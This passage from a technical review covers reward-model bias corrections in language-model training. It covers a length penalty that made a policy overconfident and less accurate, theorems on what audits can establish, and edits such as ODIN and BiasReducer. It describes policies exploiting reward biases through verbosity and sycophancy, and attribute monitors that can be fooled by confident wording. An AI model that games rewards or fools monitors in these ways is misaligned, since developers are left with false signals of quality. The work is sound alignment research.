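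These results also help show whether autoencoders find anything that reading the data would miss. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes the principles behind them. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. Of the autoencoders' 50 features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the language model's 50. The language model's principles also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. But another method, which prompts language models and clusters their output, had found that many LMArena labels conflict with safety, so discovering this preference did not require an autoencoder.

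The features describe correlations in the labels, and Movva and colleagues caution that they may not have caused people's choices. They also come from an embedding model that has no access to the reward model. A reward model trained on LMArena might penalize refusals through one internal mechanism or many, or it might respond to some other signal that accompanies them. Neither the features nor a complete list of token scores can show which. On HH-RLHF, the 32 features missed most of what the reward model had learned. Some of what they missed may depend on the prompt, which the autoencoder does not take as input.

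## Removing one bias and training on the result: the length-penalty experiment

Like most researchers who edited a reward model, Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM only on fixed responses. A developer also needs to know how a policy behaves after training on the edited reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalized long answers and trained a policy on the penalized reward. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also got more facts wrong and became overconfident.

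### Twelve training runs

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares several responses to each prompt. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model supplied the score $r$, from which the team subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\lambda = 8$, a response that is 50 tokens longer than another must score 4 points higher to tie. The team compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each value.

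They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Another language model graded the answers. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

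| | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

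Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. The team also tested for one form of sycophancy by asking the policies "are you sure?" after they answered. The penalty did not significantly change the share of correct answers that the policies then abandoned.

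The policy became more overconfident, mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, as accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4.

The team suggests that training pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because reward models tend to favor confident answers and hedging takes extra words. The paper cites an experiment by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored identical responses higher when the confidence figure appended to them was higher. But the team did not check whether the policy's rewards came to depend more on confidence under the penalty. They also did not count refusals, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

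The penalty may also have been much stronger than the bias. In another of the team's tests, this reward model's scores correlated only 0.13 with length among answers to the same prompt. The team also capped responses at 256 tokens during training, which limited how verbose any policy could become. Responses were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's with $\lambda = 8$ and stayed close to the original length with $\lambda = 4$. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy with $\lambda = 4$ is 47 to 57 percent, which is consistent with no loss. With $\lambda = 8$ it is 29 to 52 percent. The limited number of questions explains only about 3 points of uncertainty in either direction, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

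The paper also describes a similar result from Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty of the same form to three other language models, with a different reward model. The policies still deteriorated late in training, and this time the remaining fault was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

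### How a correction for length can raise confidence

To explain such results, the team describes each response by measurable properties $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and confidence. They approximate the reward model's score as a weighted sum of these properties over the audit distribution. The best weights are those of an ordinary linear regression:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi \Phi^\top]\big)^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[\Phi \, r]$$

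where $\Phi$ is the list of properties. A developer can then remove the dependence on property $i$ by subtracting its fitted contribution, which is a projection:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, the corrected score has a weight of exactly zero on property $i$, and the other weights stay the same. ArmoRM's verbosity correction is closely related but uses rank correlations. The penalty in the training runs also has this form, but the team chose its size instead of estimating it.

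Suppose a reward model puts a weight of 1 on each of length, confidence and accuracy, while people care only about accuracy. We measure each property in standard deviations from the starting policy's average and assume normal distributions. In the starting policy's responses, longer answers hedge more, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. They are also somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If the drift penalty $\beta$ is 1, the best policy's averages are the correlation matrix times the weights:

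$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0.3 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{length}} \\ w_{\text{confidence}} \\ w_{\text{accuracy}} \end{pmatrix}$$

| Property | Policy trained on the original reward (weights 1, 1, 1) | Policy trained on the corrected reward (weights 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Removing the length bonus doubles the policy's confidence, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. The bonus had favored long, hedged answers, and this offset half the effect of the confidence reward. Accuracy also falls, because longer answers had been more accurate.

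Removing a weight $a$ on length changes average confidence by $-\rho a / \beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. Confidence therefore rises only if longer answers tend to be less confident. If they tend to be more confident, correcting for length reduces both biases.

The audit would not reveal these side effects, because they depend on correlations in the starting policy's responses, which the audit does not measure. If the three properties were uncorrelated in the audit distribution, the regression would still give weights of 1, 1 and 1, and the correction would still remove the length weight exactly.

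The estimated weight also depends on which responses the developer audits, because real reward models are not weighted sums. In the team's example, the score includes the square of length, again measured from the average. An audit set of average length gives length a weight of 1.0. An audit set 1.5 standard deviations shorter gives it a weight of −1.4, because lengthening very short responses brings them closer to the average and shrinks the squared term. Subtracting the average-length set's estimate lowers true quality by 0.10, while subtracting the short set's estimate raises it by 0.14. The reward model and the starting policy are the same in both cases.

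### What an audit can and can't establish

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves two theorems about such corrections. The theorems distinguish four outcomes, depending on whether the correction improves true quality and whether it changes the policy's average on some other unwanted property. The table extends the example above to four starting policies, again with $\beta = 1$.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
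|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The impossibility theorem states that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes. The reward model, the correction and the audit responses are the same in all four rows, so every such score is also the same. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response. Adding more test categories to a benchmark does not help, because those categories also consist of fixed responses.

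The proof in the paper uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where the table has −0.5. As a result, the unwanted property decreases in the proof's examples of contaminated success and bias substitution. The paper's definitions count any change in an unwanted property, including an improvement, so the label "bias substitution" alone does not mean that a second bias got worse. The theorem still holds, since reversing the sign produces cases in which a bias grows.

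The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the reward and drift penalty, and that the audited responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. A developer who audits the starting policy's responses and knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

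Audit scores can still be useful on average under the theorem. The paper reviews an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after PPO. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, even though it can't certify a particular correction.

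Developers can instead train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare true quality and every unwanted property in the two policies' responses. The sufficiency theorem shows that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome correctly. The proof takes only a few lines because the paper defines the four outcomes by these same quantities.

The method's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Developers need a trustworthy measure of quality, and the choice matters, since there was a large loss on TriviaQA but none on MMLU. They also need a complete list of unwanted properties, because they can rule out substitution only among the properties they measure. The method compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others.

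Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving all of a reward model's scores leaves every ranking unchanged, but has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so the team recommends reporting the standard deviation before and after correction. The team also recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families.

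### Existing length corrections

The team retested two published corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' correction fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. The linear edit by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues removes the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long answers from short ones. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 responses, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest. This takes less compute than training and can substitute for it, since both methods favor whatever the reward model scores highly.

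The table shows the average absolute correlation between score and length, and the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Correction | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.076 | 62.1% |
| Fitted curve | 0.116 | 0.096 | 61.2% |
| Linear edit | 0.035 | 0.007 | 62.8% |

Across all AlpacaEval responses, the fitted curve reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. During training, however, a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the dependence on length grew slightly. Three of the five reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. On GSM8K, the average dependence on length for the four more recent reward models rose from 0.02 to 0.12.

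The effects on the chosen answers were mostly small. With the fitted curve, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the new choices 48.2 to 51.2 percent of the time, depending on the reward model. The linear edit did better for four of the five reward models but lowered the rate for the fifth to 46.2 percent. This comparison may favor the linear edit, because three of its inventors worked on the study and the team did not tune the strength of the fitted curve.

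Shinoda and colleagues used policy training to test the fitted curve, a length penalty, and their own method of fixing biased neurons. They had reward models choose the best and worst of five existing responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO. The table averages the results across two policies and two reward models. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with and without an adjustment for length.

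| Correction | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Length compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 53.3% | 7.79 | 100% |
| Length penalty | 52.8% | 47.9% | 7.72 | 78% |
| Fitted curve | 50.9% | 50.4% | 7.71 | 87% |
| Fixed neurons | 49.6% | 54.6% | 7.80 | 99% |

All three corrections raised the adjusted win rate in every pairing. The length penalty raised it most but also lowered the raw win rate most. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the two length corrections penalize long answers more than necessary. The raw win rate may also have fallen because the judge favors long answers, in which case some of the drop would occur even if the shorter answers were just as good. Fixing the neurons improved both win rates on average but barely shortened the responses, so its benefit did not come from reducing verbosity. A judge's overall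 preference doesn't measure whether a policy has become overconfident, so these results don't rule out the problem the Stanford team found.

### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these, the corrections described above, the evidence comes from the team's own retests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other properties to rule out that the bias had shifted to one of them. The remaining thirteen, including ArmoRM, did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

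This is evidence of a gap in testing, not of widespread failure. The twelve favorable results are real improvements on the measures their researchers used, but the standard of proof is so strict that a method fails it if even one relevant property goes unmeasured.

One of the failures was an overcorrection. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that preferred answers were, on average, no longer than rejected ones. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. Some of the preference for length that they removed had evidently reflected quality.

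### Training on separate attribute scores

ODIN, introduced by another group in 2024, was an early attempt to deal with length bias by decomposition. Its reward model has two heads. One learns a score that correlates with length, and the other, the quality head, learns a score that does not. Only the quality head's score is used to train the policy. According to the review in *Reward Bias Substitution*, this brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on an ordinary reward when their responses were equally long.

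Later comparisons were less favorable. Bu and colleagues rebuilt ODIN and compared its policy with one trained on an ordinary reward. A judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28 percent of cases and the ordinary policy in 31 percent, but ODIN's responses were about a fifth shorter, so the comparison was not at equal length. Kim and colleagues found that ODIN clearly lost, but their ODIN policy did worse than its own starting point, which suggests that the training may have failed.

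Bu and colleagues then kept the length score instead of discarding it and let the model learn how much length should count for each prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate weights its attributes. Their policy won 37 percent of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28 percent, and its responses were still 13 percent shorter. This supports the view that length is useful for some prompts, though the result comes from one training run, reported without error bars.

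Separate scores can also reveal a trade-off. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that the paper reviews, three reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. When the researchers gave relevance more weight, the policy's responses became shorter and its factuality and completeness scores fell. A single combined score could have risen despite these declines. The scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't establish how the responses' actual accuracy changed. Nvidia's policy trained on HelpSteer2 attributes is a reason for caution, since its TruthfulQA score fell even though correctness had the largest weight.

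GPRL (2026), a more recent method, trains a policy on several preference scores and uses a controller to limit how far training drifts. It outperformed GRPO with a single score on four benchmarks. The comparison exaggerates this advantage because it used the single-score policy after its performance had peaked. The researchers reported only one side effect, length.

### BiasReducer

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit an already trained reward model to reduce its dependence on length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. They train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the model's internal states for preferred and rejected responses, and assign one of the network's features to each attribute. They use measured differences, such as word counts, to train each feature to track its attribute, and controlled rewrites,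 such as a longer version of the same answer, to set which direction means "more".

For each attribute $a$, they compute the covariance $C_a$ between the internal state $h$ and the feature's activation. They then change the reward head's weights $w$ to

$$w' = w - \lambda_a \, \frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a} \, C_a$$

Setting $\lambda_a = 1$ removes all covariance between the score and the feature in the data used for the edit. The method chooses a separate strength for each attribute, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the reward model may lose on held-out preferences. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores and combines up to four edits. This step requires responses and scores but no preference labels.

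The improvement depended heavily on the direction of the edit. Subtracting the vector that the network uses to reconstruct an attribute improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 0.5 points on average, while a single edit along the covariance improved it by 6.2. A developer who has found a feature for an attribute therefore does not necessarily know how to remove the attribute's influence on the score.

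RM-Mistral-7B is the reward model in which He and colleagues suspected six biases. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one policy on the original model and another on the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
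| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The experiment is good evidence that attribute-based edits can reduce reward exploitation. Training on the original reward made both policies more verbose and more sycophantic. Training on the edited reward prevented about three quarters of the increase in verbosity for Qwen and lowered Llama's verbosity below its starting level. It also lowered sycophancy below its starting level in both policies. Judged quality was higher with the edited reward than with the original for Qwen, and practically the same for Llama.

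The experiment also comes closer than most to meeting the sufficiency theorem's requirements, because it measures several properties of responses from policies trained with and without the correction. But its main results omit confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that revealed the damage from the length penalty. The edits can target confidence directly, so they may avoid similar damage, but confirming this would require a test such as TriviaQA with stated probabilities. A judge's overall quality score might miss factual errors in fluent answers.

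### Using attribute scores to monitor a policy

The sufficiency theorem suggests that developers could use attributes to measure what a policy is doing, as well as combining them into a reward. They would score the responses of policies trained with and without a correction and compare the averages. If truthfulness fell along with verbosity, they would know that the correction had a drawback, even if the total score had improved. Attribute scores can be computed throughout training, when collecting human ratings would be too expensive.

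ArmoRM's nineteen attributes would cover only part of the list. They omit confidence but include truthfulness and verbosity, which are relevant to the length experiment. A developer could add attributes for known risks, as BiasReducer does for confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

These scores would be useful only if they stayed accurate on the policy's new responses. An attribute head uses the same internal state as the reward, so a response that gets too high a reward may also get too high an attribute score. For instance, if a truthfulness score rises with confident wording, it could improve while the policy makes more false claims. The scores can be imprecise even on ordinary data. BiasReducer's features had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the measurements they were supposed to track. Averaging over many responses largely cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that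 grows during training.

A reward model may also be unable to measure some attributes independently, even if it lists them separately. The Stanford paper cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that responses exploiting sycophancy and responses exploiting length had very similar internal representations. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also detected the other, and a policy trained to exploit only one bias increased both.

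Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring properties without the reward model. They can count words with a program, and test accuracy and calibration with questions that have known answers. For qualities that only a trained model or a person can judge, they could have people rate a sample of the policy's responses at several points in training and check whether the attribute scores still agree with those ratings.
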